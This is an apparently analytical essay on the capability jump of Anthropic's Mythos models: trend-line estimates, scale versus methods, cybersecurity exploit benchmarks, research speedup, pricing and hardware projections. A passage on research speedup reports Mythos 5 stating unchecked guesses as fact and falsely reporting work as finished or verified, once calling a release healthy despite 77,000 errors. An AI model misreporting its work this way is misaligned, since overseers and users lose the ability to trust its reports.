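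Greenblatt gives a larger figure, about eight months of progress, because he counts from Opus 4.6. At the old pace, 8.4 points would have taken a little over seven months, and two of those months had already passed. He adds some progress that he thinks the benchmarks missed. He recalls that before the announcement he would have guessed six or seven months, so the gain was only slightly larger than he expected from the next big model.

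Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, so counting from then instead of from the announcement would add about six weeks to the lead. Anthropic also uses its other models before release, but Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* suggests that the delay was probably longer than usual for Mythos Preview. If so, counting from the announcement makes the lead look smaller than it was.

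### Whether the benchmarks exaggerated the gain

Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and got wide error bars for Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one, so Mythos Preview's score depended on the few that were still difficult for it. The resampling also could not show whether the whole set of benchmarks favored Anthropic's models, because every sample came from that same set.

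A later change in the set of evaluations changed Mythos Preview's score much more than it changed the model's lead over Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. On the smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3, almost three points below the value Greenblatt had read from the chart. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, so Mythos Preview led it by 4.2 points, while the figures from the old trend line imply a lead of about 4.5.

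The more serious doubt is whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the industry as well as Anthropic's own trend. Naam used Claude to convert the AECI scores to Epoch's public scale, on which Mythos Preview looked less exceptional. His chart's score for at least one older model, Claude 3 Opus, does not match its public score, so his conversion may contain errors.

Converting Mythos Preview's AECI score to Epoch's public scale gives a similar result. Epoch's scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 143, 147 and 155, each about 2.4 points above Greenblatt's reading of the AECI chart. Adding the same amount to Mythos Preview's score gives about 163.4. The industry's trend, starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and rising 14 points a year, reaches 159.3 by April 7. On this estimate, Mythos Preview was about three and a half months ahead of the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the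 same scale later in April, which puts Mythos Preview's estimated score less than two points above that month's best rival.

This conversion probably gives a slightly high score. Anthropic warns that few models and tests connect its internal results to the public ones, and Claude Fable 5, which it launched with Mythos 5 in June, scored only 162.5 on Epoch's index. Epoch gives Fable 5's score an uncertainty of about three points in either direction, and the same uncertainty in the converted score would cover most of the gap to the industry's trend. The evidence for a jump within Anthropic is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a jump across the industry.

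### A time horizon beyond the longest tasks

METR's tasks were too short for the time horizon to provide an independent check. METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is the longest it can measure reliably.

METR's result cannot settle the question because it fits both a gain on Anthropic's old trend and a gain of 8.4 ECI points. A rough calculation assumes that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, starting from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Two months on the old trend would have added about 2.3 points and raised Mythos Preview's horizon to 16 or 17 hours, while a gain of 8.4 points would have raised it to about 39 hours.

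The 80% horizon is shorter, so METR could still measure it. Greenblatt judged that the best publicly available models had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in early April. From the AECI chart, he extrapolated one of about three and a half hours for Mythos Preview. This forecast assumes that the index and the horizon keep rising together, so it adds no independent evidence of a jump.

### The lead in cybersecurity

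*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) measured Mythos Preview's progress in cybersecurity alone, a field where difficult tests were still available. It combined about 15 benchmarks into one index with the method Epoch AI uses for the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

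The benchmarks mostly measure the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage of a known weakness. How large the gain looks depends on how hard the test is, as Anthropic found in tests without safeguards:

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, reproducing known weaknesses | 65.2% | 73.1% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench, steps toward a full exploit (out of 16) | 3.2 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
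| Firefox, full working exploit | 0% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

Scores on CyberGym are already close to the highest achievable, so even a model far better than Opus 4.7 can gain only a few points. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 percent of the tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and suspects that the practical limit on scores is lower than the remaining 95 percent. The Firefox result, by contrast, may overstate the gain. Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, so once Mythos Preview could exploit those, it succeeded from many different starting points. It still outperformed the older models after Anthropic removed both bugs from the test.

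The evidence of a gain is weaker for finding new vulnerabilities. Epoch AI reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations was 142 percent above their 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same bugs with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

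Epoch's estimate of a seven-month lead therefore applies to exploit writing and may not carry over to general ability. But favorable internal tests alone can't easily explain the lead, because much of the gain appeared on benchmarks made outside Anthropic, including those of the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 was also above the trend, so part of the lead reflects faster progress across the industry in this field.

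### How much of the gain came from size

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved but keeps the details secret, except for what it showed outside reviewers. It calls this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it can least support in public.

Anthropic was answering a different question, whether AI had begun to speed up its own development, and its answer is plausible. The models that helped build Mythos Preview were older and weaker. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but that gain came too late to help build it. Anthropic calculates that a fourfold gain in productivity less than doubles the speed of overall progress, because research also needs compute. Greenblatt estimates that the same gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.75. Several early reports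 that the model had made major discoveries also turned out to be overstated.

A larger model could still be the cause of the gains. The human research may have been what made it possible to train a larger model successfully. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview's gains came substantially from pretraining that was larger, better or both.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released at almost the same time as Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Zvi takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could make use of its extra size. The comparison is evidence against the explanation that post-training had improved in general, because Anthropic could probably have applied that improvement to both models. It is weaker evidence against an improvement in pretraining, because Opus 4.7 may have been built on an older pretraining run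 that lacked it.

Epoch AI's trends allow a rough check on whether size could account for the 4.5-point gap between the two models. Training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. The industry's best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 6 points for models without reasoning training. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 12 points at the faster rate and 5 at the slower one.

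| Estimate of Mythos Preview's compute | Effective compute relative to Opus | Predicted gain, slower rate | Predicted gain, faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3x | 2 points | 4 points |
| Nesov, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6x | 4 points | 9 points |

Both rows use Nesov's figures for Opus and for the benefit of sparsity. The faster rate probably overstates the effect of scale, since it includes the gains from teaching models to reason. At the slower rate, size would explain a bit less than half of the difference if we use Greenblatt's compute figure, and almost all of it if we use Nesov's. A larger model may also learn more from reinforcement learning, which would raise both shares. Size was therefore probably an important cause, but the compute is too uncertain for anyone outside Anthropic to say it was the main one.

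Epoch's cyber index contains some evidence that post-training also mattered. It includes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint and the one that partners received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and the April version was much stronger. Two checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters, so the improvement must come from further training. Without that training, the larger model would have been about three months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity instead of seven.

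### Evidence that could separate size from methods

Anthropic could answer the question most directly with its pretraining loss records. If Mythos Preview's loss is on the scaling curve of smaller models trained with Anthropic's older methods, scale explains the improvement in pretraining. If its loss is well below the curve, better methods or data contributed, and the gap shows how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same loss. Anthropic would need to publish only two or three numbers, none of which would reveal what the research advance was.

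A more expensive test would be to train a model of Opus's size with everything that went into Mythos Preview except the extra parameters and compute. The gain would have come from size if this model only reached the old trend line, and from methods if it came close to Mythos Preview. In the second case, Anthropic could have sold much the same abilities at a fifth of the price. A developer has good commercial reasons to run this experiment, but outsiders could understand the result only if the developer also said which parts of the training had changed.

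Outsiders can look at which abilities improved for evidence of what caused the gain. A large improvement in factual recall without web search, like the one in GPT-4.5, would suggest that Mythos Preview has many more parameters than Opus. Large gains only in coding would suggest that reinforcement learning was the cause. The test is imperfect, because better training data can also improve recall, and a larger model can gain more in coding from the same reinforcement learning. Chip counts and the length of the training run would narrow the range between Greenblatt's and Nesov's estimates. That range currently affects the answer more than any of the benchmark scores.

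## Mid-2026 onwards: whether an early larger model changes when later capabilities arrive

Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year. When progress follows a straight line, such a gain converts directly into time:

Months ahead = 12 × (points above the trend / points the trend rises in a year)

For Mythos Preview this gives 12 × 5.8 / 13.6, or about five months. The result describes one model on the day it was announced. The timing of the next important capability depends on how later models progress.

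### Three dates for the same capability

Suppose a capability requires a score 20 points above the old line's value on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The date at which Anthropic reaches it differs by almost a year between the three cases:

| What happens after Mythos Preview | Years needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later models fall back to the old line | 20 / 13.6 | 17.6 | September 2027 |
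| Level shift: old pace from the new level | (20 − 5.8) / 13.6 | 12.5 | April 2027 |
| Slope change: 1.86 times the old pace | (20 − 5.8) / 25.3 | 6.7 | October 2026 |

The ratio of 1.86 is the lower of the two Anthropic calculated in April. In the first case, only the larger model's own abilities arrive early. After a level shift, every later capability comes five months early. With a steeper slope, the time gained keeps growing, so the capability in the table comes 11 months early and one that requires 40 points comes 19 months early.

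All three cases assume that Anthropic would have stayed on the old line without the larger model. It might have done slightly better by spending the same compute on experiments or smaller models.

### One gain from size, repeated gains or a faster trend

Some observers expected a one-time gain. They think a model's score rises steadily with time and with the logarithm of its size, so when a developer adds a larger tier, its scores jump once and then rise at the old pace. On this view, if Anthropic had sold only smaller models until 2026 and then trained its first Opus, that Opus would have shown a similar jump.

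The best evidence for this view was Opus 4.7, which stayed close to the old line in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded Opus 4.7 did not match Mythos. Opus 4.8 was also on the line in May. A single gain from size fits either of the first two cases. The higher level lasts if the developer keeps training models of the new size, but may not if it returns to the old size, as OpenAI did after GPT-4.5.

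Others saw a return to repeated scaling. They thought Anthropic had probably built the Claude models from 4 to 4.6 on one pretrained model, with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. In their view, Mythos Preview provided a new, larger base, so the gains from reinforcement learning on it were still to come, and developers could then scale up pretraining several more times.

Repeated jumps would amount to a steeper slope only if they came often. One 5.8-point jump a year would raise the average pace to 19.4 points a year, or 1.43 times the old one. Reaching 1.86 times would take a jump every six months. By Nesov's estimate, Mythos 5 had about six times the effective compute of recent Opus models. Two such steps a year would multiply effective compute by 36 each year, on top of the growth the old line already reflects. How long any developer could continue depends on the supply of chips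 and money.

The third possibility was that progress had become faster. One calculation assumed a threefold speedup, roughly the middle of Anthropic's two ratios, which reduced the doubling time of the 50% time horizon from three months to one. Starting from 87 hours for Mythos Preview, the horizon would reach about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The calculation's author considered this unlikely and thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

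By June, that scenario implied a horizon of about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. METR tested Mythos 5 at the time and judged that it was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, according to an excerpt of METR's report in Anthropic's system card for the model. This is evidence against the scenario but doesn't rule it out, because full and reliable automation is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time.

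### What the next models scored

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and sold the same model to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Its AECI score was 161.3. On the same version of the index, the best snapshot of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, which puts the old line at about 153.1 in early April. From there, each case gives a prediction for the next two models that reached Anthropic's frontier:

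| | Measured score | 95% interval | Old line | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 155.5 | 161.3 | 163.3 |
| Opus 5, July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 157.1 | 162.9 | 166.4 |

Both scores are closest to what a level shift would predict. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, describing the old trend as "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". The intervals exclude the old line, though only narrowly for Opus 5, but they include the steeper slope. As with Mythos Preview, they don't account for any bias in Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

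Opus 5 is the more informative result. According to Anthropic, it was the first Opus model above the old line, and its score is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. If Mythos Preview had gained only from its size, Opus 5, which is in the smaller tier, should have stayed on the old line unless Anthropic had also made Opus larger. Anthropic saw no further change of slope in this result but called the picture "not conclusive".

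The three cases' predicted scores move apart over time, reaching about 161, 167 and 174 by early November, so later measurements can distinguish the cases better than those from the summer. The main later evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which appears to favor the steeper slope.

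However, a sudden jump makes a straight line fitted across it steeper. If the models are evenly spread over a year and a jump of 5.8 points comes in the middle, the fitted slope rises by 1.5 × 5.8, or 8.7 points a year, to 22.3 points a year. That is 1.64 times the old pace, so the jump alone is enough to reach METR's interval, which starts at 1.5, but not its central estimate. The remaining difference may be noise or a real acceleration. METR's period also starts six months before Mythos Preview, so the larger model cannot have caused any acceleration in the first half of that period.

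For the industry as a whole, events looked more like the first case. By the rough conversion to Epoch's scale, Mythos Preview was about three and a half months ahead of the industry's trend in April. In June, Fable 5 was within about a point of that trend. Each score is uncertain by around three points, so the length of the lead is unclear, but it seems to have largely disappeared within a few months.

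The gap between Anthropic's two tiers also stayed small. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the new Opus as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work. The larger tier moved ahead again on November 9 with Fable 5.2, which beat Opus 5.5 on most of the benchmarks Anthropic used, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. On the programming test FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent.

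### Abilities that smaller models gained later

Two models with the same index score can differ greatly in a particular ability. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 overall but was much weaker at turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. These are results from Anthropic's tests without safeguards:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, attempts with a full working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
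| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, so the gap may come from training as well as size.

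The cybersecurity gap closed in September, five and a half months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in its system card. The interval is close to the five months the formula gives for general ability. But one case cannot show that the formula works for individual skills, and Epoch AI had estimated a seven-month lead in cybersecurity.

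Progress was also uneven on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as the two Mythos models. But Mythos Preview remained the only model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had higher index scores but never completed it. A date taken from a trend line therefore applies to average ability, and a single skill can appear earlier and then be missing from a later model.

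### Teaching smaller models

A larger model can help train its successors through distillation. A smaller model trained on the larger model's solutions learns from every token, as in pretraining, and the larger model has already done the computation needed to find them.

Anthropic says that the training data for Mythos 5 included synthetic data from other models, but does not name them. Distillation from a Mythos model could explain why Opus 5 scored above the old line less than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but so could an improvement in pretraining.

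Opus 4.7 may also have learned from Mythos Preview. If so, it would have needed the larger, stronger model just to stay on the old trend line, and without that model, Anthropic's ordinary models might have fallen behind.

Distillation mostly lowers the price of existing abilities, because a model that only imitates its teacher does not gain new ones. It can indirectly advance frontier capabilities, since the same reinforcement learning budget covers more attempts by the cheaper model, and some of those may solve problems that the teacher could not.

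Rivals can also use distillation, which shortens the first developer's lead. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, two months after Opus 4.7 came out, and it performed about as well as that model on some benchmarks. Nobody outside Z.ai can say how much of this came from distillation. Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable 5 to detect distillation attempts. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company described the protections in Fable 5.2 as its strongest yet.

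### Speeding up AI research

The other route is through research. If a larger model makes the developer's staff more productive, they can build its successors sooner, which turns a one-time gain in capability into faster ongoing progress.

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview came from an informal poll on its internal chat system. Staff who chose to take part gave 130 responses. They picked from fixed options instead of entering their own figure, and the question included an example that may have influenced them. Anthropic also warned against trusting such quick answers, since people had moved to different work as the models improved.

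Estimates differ on how much such a gain speeds up progress. Suppose that, with compute fixed, the speed is proportional to productivity raised to some power. Greenblatt's estimate for a fourfold gain implies a power of 0.40. Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40-fold, which implies a power of 0.19. The two views give very different results:

| | Greenblatt | Anthropic |
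|---|---|---|
| Speedup from a fourfold gain in productivity | 1.75x | 1.3x |
| Gain in productivity needed to double the pace | 5.6x | 40x |
| Months to the capability 20 points up, starting from Mythos Preview's level | 7 | 10 |

Without any speedup, the level shift gives 12.5 months. The last row is too optimistic under either view, because the old line already includes the help staff were getting from earlier models.

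The next two models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, showed no sign of such an effect. If help from Mythos Preview had compounded, they should have moved further above the trend, but they stayed about as far above it as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for 15 weeks when it released Mythos 5. That may have been too late to influence pretraining, but it left time for Mythos Preview to help with post-training.

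Anthropic's internal measures support the same reading. In June, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on its progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling in pace. In July, it wrote only "short" in the corresponding sentence about Opus 5. The company found that the speedup was concentrated in engineering work, with less in research judgment, and saw no sudden change in its measures when staff began using Opus 5. Anthropic publishes few of these measures, so outsiders cannot check them.

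Its examples of Mythos 5's mistakes help explain why productive engineers did not double the pace of research. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Mythos 5 stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it was not. In one case, while monitoring a software release, it looked for a single type of error and called the release healthy, although 77,000 errors of another type had accumulated. Finding and repairing such mistakes takes up part of the time saved.

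In outside testing in September, METR (2026) tried to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. According to Anthropic, the results agreed with its own finding of no sustained doubling caused by AI.

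METR's longer assessment in November is harder to reconcile with that finding because its central estimate is 1.9, nearly a doubling, but both can be true. METR's figure measures how fast the scores rose for any reason, including larger models and more compute, while Anthropic's covers only the part caused by AI assistance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's latest judgment on automated research under a heading that contains a complaint about being "gaslit".

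### Improvements that work better at larger scale

A larger training run could also speed up later progress by making better methods more useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that most past improvements in pretraining depended on scale, saving more compute in large runs than in small ones.

The argument draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measured how much more compute an old method needs to match the loss of a new one. Replacing the LSTM, an older language model design, with the transformer, which all current models use, reduced the compute needed about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. Using Hoffmann's split between model size and data instead of Kaplan's makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP, but reduces compute tenfold or more at the frontier. The smaller refinements made to the transformer since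 2017 together reduced compute only 1.3-fold, compared with the 3.5-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects.

From 2017 to 2025, improvements of all kinds raised efficiency about 21,400-fold as compute grew, doubling it every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have raised it only 155-fold, doubling it every 13 months. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to the transformer, so the other improvements alone would have raised efficiency even more slowly.

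These figures give a rough estimate of how much a tenfold larger training run adds to the value of one new method. If the frontier is at 10²⁶ FLOP, the benefit of Hoffmann's split grew about 1.5-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, and the benefit of the transformer over the LSTM grew about 2.2-fold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 5 to 12 points on the index, so the extra benefit is between 1 and 4 points, or at most three and a half months of progress at Anthropic's old pace.

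A developer with the largest runs would get this bonus again with each new method of this kind. It would also find such methods more easily, because a large improvement stands out even in a badly run experiment. Both effects could make its slope slightly steeper while it has more compute than its rivals. But a rival that later reaches the same compute gets the same benefit from the same method and can notice the method just as easily, so a temporary lead seems more likely than a lasting change for the industry.

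The evidence is good for pretraining loss but weak for the abilities that users notice. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. Its reasons are that a model must sometimes succeed before training can strengthen its successes, and that small models stop improving at a lower level. No experiment has measured this cleanly. Some methods become less useful with scale. One study found that filtering the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

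The formula for months ahead assumes that the old trend line continues by itself, so the rest of the industry catches up simply by waiting. If most improvements need growing compute, the line would flatten when developers stopped scaling, and a larger model would stay ahead for longer than five months.

### From the first model with an ability to wide use

An ability that exists at $125 per million output tokens is out of reach for most uses. The date at which it becomes affordable depends on how fast the price falls, and in 2026 Anthropic's prices fell quickly:

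| Month in 2026 | Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | $125 |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $50 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | $20 |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $40 |

The November figure comes from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), where Anthropic also promises output up to 30 percent faster than from the 5.1 models. The Opus 5.5 price comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

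The price of output at about the level of Fable 5 or better fell from $50 to $20 in three and a half months. Estimates of the usual decline vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls threefold each year. If running costs fell equally fast, the same price drop would take ten months. Another common estimate, that the price of a given capability falls by 90 percent a year, implies about five months.

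Anthropic's prices can't show which estimate is right, because they include a profit margin. Dylan Patel puts the gross margin on Opus 4.8 at 80 percent. If Fable 5 had the same margin, only $10 of its $50 price was cost, and Anthropic could have lowered the price to $20 without any technical progress. The $125 price is even less useful as a starting point, since Anthropic may have set it to limit demand.

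Price per token can also be misleading, because models differ in how many tokens they need. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Opus 5.5 at its highest setting wrote 260 million output tokens, about three times the median for the models compared. At $20 per million, those tokens accounted for $5,200 of the $8,708 bill. A model can also cost less to run by using fewer tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 costs 25 percent less than Fable 5 for typical workloads.

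An ability usually becomes affordable when the smaller tier gains it, and the smaller tier now follows the larger one more closely. In April, Opus 4.7 was 4.8 points below the shifted line, or about four months of progress behind. At that point, a customer limited to Opus prices had gained almost nothing from Mythos Preview. In July, Opus 5 was less than a month behind the line.

After a level shift, the capability 20 points higher first appears 12.5 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It reaches the smaller tier at 13 to 17 months, depending on which of the two delays applies. Without the larger model, it would have arrived there at 17.6 months. The larger model therefore brings the first example forward by five months and the affordable version by one to four months.

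The same pattern holds one tier down. On June 30, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) described the model's performance as close to that of Opus 4.8, which had been released a month earlier. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens at first and $15 from September, compared with $25 for Opus 4.8.

Ord's work on running costs gives a reason to expect longer delays. He argues that the hourly cost of some models is already close to a human worker's. If each new step in capability requires exponentially more tokens, prices for old abilities can fall quickly while the newest ability stays too expensive to use widely. One forum commenter suggested that an AI able to automate programming might exist in 2031 but become economical only in 2035.

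In reply, a forecaster pointed out that more reasoning often cannot replace a better model at any price. In METR's tests, GPT-4o stopped improving at tasks of around ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 passed two hours. No amount of spending on GPT-4o would therefore have completed a two-hour task. Once an ability exists, costs tend to fall fast. About two months after Sonnet 4.5 achieved a high coding score, Claude Opus 4.5 matched it with a fifth of the tokens. Opus cost up to 1.7 times as much per token, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

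An expensive first version is still a real advance, as argued in the reply, but few people may be able to use it, for the reasons Ord gives. How much the delay matters depends on the task. A company looking for one serious vulnerability can pay Mythos prices because it needs the result only once. For everyday work, Mowshowitz found in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 was often not worth using over Opus 4.8 because it was so much slower and more expensive.

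Customers can avoid part of the delay by using the larger model only for the hardest steps. Goel reports that smaller Claude models can consult Fable 5.2 on difficult problems, and that Fable 5.2 can delegate simpler tasks to them. If Fable 5.2 writes one token in ten and Opus 5.5 writes the rest, the average price is $22 per million output tokens, 10 percent more than Opus 5.5 alone.

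## 2027 to 2031: how many more such steps hardware, data and money allow

A developer can repeat a step like the one to Mythos 5 only if it has chips that can serve the larger model, more compute and text to train it, and funding. Nesov, who estimated the size of the Mythos models, has used these limits to project the largest model of each year to 2031. His projections are one analyst's work, based on planned chips and guesses about models whose sizes no company has published, but he shows his calculations, so others can check them or change an assumption.

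### How large a model the hardware can serve

Chips must read a model's parameters on every pass, so operators try to keep the model within one group of chips joined by very fast links, or a short chain of such groups. Nesov assumes a target of 80 tokens a second, with speculative decoding yielding three tokens per pass, so each pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds.

Suppose a group takes T milliseconds to read all its memory, half of which holds parameters and half users' stored contexts. In a chain of n groups, a pass must read the parameters in every group, which takes n × T/2. Reading the contexts adds T/2 in total, because each group serves only one in n of the users at any moment. The limit is therefore

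(n + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5, or n ≤ 75/T − 1

At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters fill half a terabyte. The largest model, in trillions of parameters, is therefore the number of groups times the terabytes of memory in each:

| Year and Nvidia hardware | Memory per group | Time to read it | Groups in the chain | Most total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
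| 2025, GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| 2026, GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| 2027, Rubin rack | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| 2028, Rubin Ultra rack | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |
| 2030, eight linked Feynman racks | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2,900 trillion |

These are the years when Nesov expects enough of the hardware to be in place. Rubin racks have no more memory than GB300 racks but read it almost three times as fast, so an operator can chain four Rubin racks together.

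By this estimate, hardware limited model size most in 2024. The best model for that year's training compute would have had 4.2 trillion total parameters, over three times what the available servers could run at this speed, which is another reason models of the period were small. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters and calculates that the servers available at its release could have run a model of that size at no more than 44 tokens a second.

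The ceiling on model size rises if customers accept slower output and halves if parameters are stored at 8 bits. Nesov leaves out network delays, which would lower it further.

### From 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters

Nesov works out the size of each model from its training compute. He starts from 40 training tokens per parameter, the best ratio Meta found for a dense model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Measurements from 2025 suggest the best ratio is three times as high at 8x sparsity and six times as high at 30x, which gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

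The 2026 model is trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and has 1.3 trillion active parameters, or 10 trillion in total at 8x sparsity. The 2028 model is trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough for 3.7 trillion active parameters at the best ratio of training tokens to active parameters. There won't be enough text for that ratio, so Nesov raises the active parameters to 7.9 trillion, which gives a total of about 240 trillion at 30x sparsity.

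The total therefore grows 24-fold in two years, for three reasons:

- More training compute, after allowing for the higher token ratio, makes the model 2.8 times larger.
- The shortage of text makes it another 2.1 times larger.
- The change from 8x to 30x sparsity multiplies the total by 3.75.

On a logarithmic scale, only a third of the growth comes from extra training compute. The largest part comes from sparsity, which becomes practical at this level only when racks have much more memory. A 30x-sparse model in 2027 would need 96 trillion parameters, just above that year's ceiling.

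| Model of | Power for the run | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
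| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

From 2028, every model in the table is well below the hardware ceiling, so training compute becomes the tighter limit.

The projection's assumptions about sparsity and hardware are open to doubt. One reader argued for the formula by Li and colleagues, in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters keeps rising with compute. Nesov replied that his ratios are already far above Hoffmann's 20 and he expects them to stay roughly stable. He accepts that high sparsity helps less when text is scarce, because sparse models need more text.

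The hardware doubt concerns Kyber, the large rack Nvidia planned for Rubin Ultra. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nvidia has delayed Kyber, which may arrive only with the later Feynman chips. Nesov expects substitutes by 2028. For example, Google's upcoming TPU 8i chips will form groups with 295 terabytes of memory. By the formula above, one such group could serve a model with 240 trillion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, but not at 8.

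If no substitute arrives and developers stay at 8x sparsity, Nesov's rules give a 2028 model with about 9 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters, which fits on ordinary Rubin racks. That is less than a third of the projected 240 trillion total parameters, and the model would lose up to half of the effective compute. The forecast of total parameters is therefore much less certain than the forecast of around 8 trillion active parameters.

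### What these models would cost to run

Nesov projects that between 2026 and 2028 the number of active parameters, which sets the cost of input tokens, will grow sixfold, while chips will become 3.5 times as fast and cost 1.8 times as much per hour. The cost of an input token would therefore rise about threefold (6 × 1.8 / 3.5).

Output costs depend mostly on memory reads, and Nesov assumes that the stored context per token grows with the square root of the active parameters, from 230 kilobytes in 2026 to 560 in 2028. This rule is a guess, and the open models he used to set it differ by a factor of 20 in how much they store per token relative to that square root.

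| Per million tokens, input / output | 2026 model | 2028 model | 2031 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 trillion | 240 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Estimated cost | $0.79 / $12.50 | $2.50 / $46 | $12.30 / $67 |
| Price | $10 / $50 | $14 / $70 | $30 / $150 |
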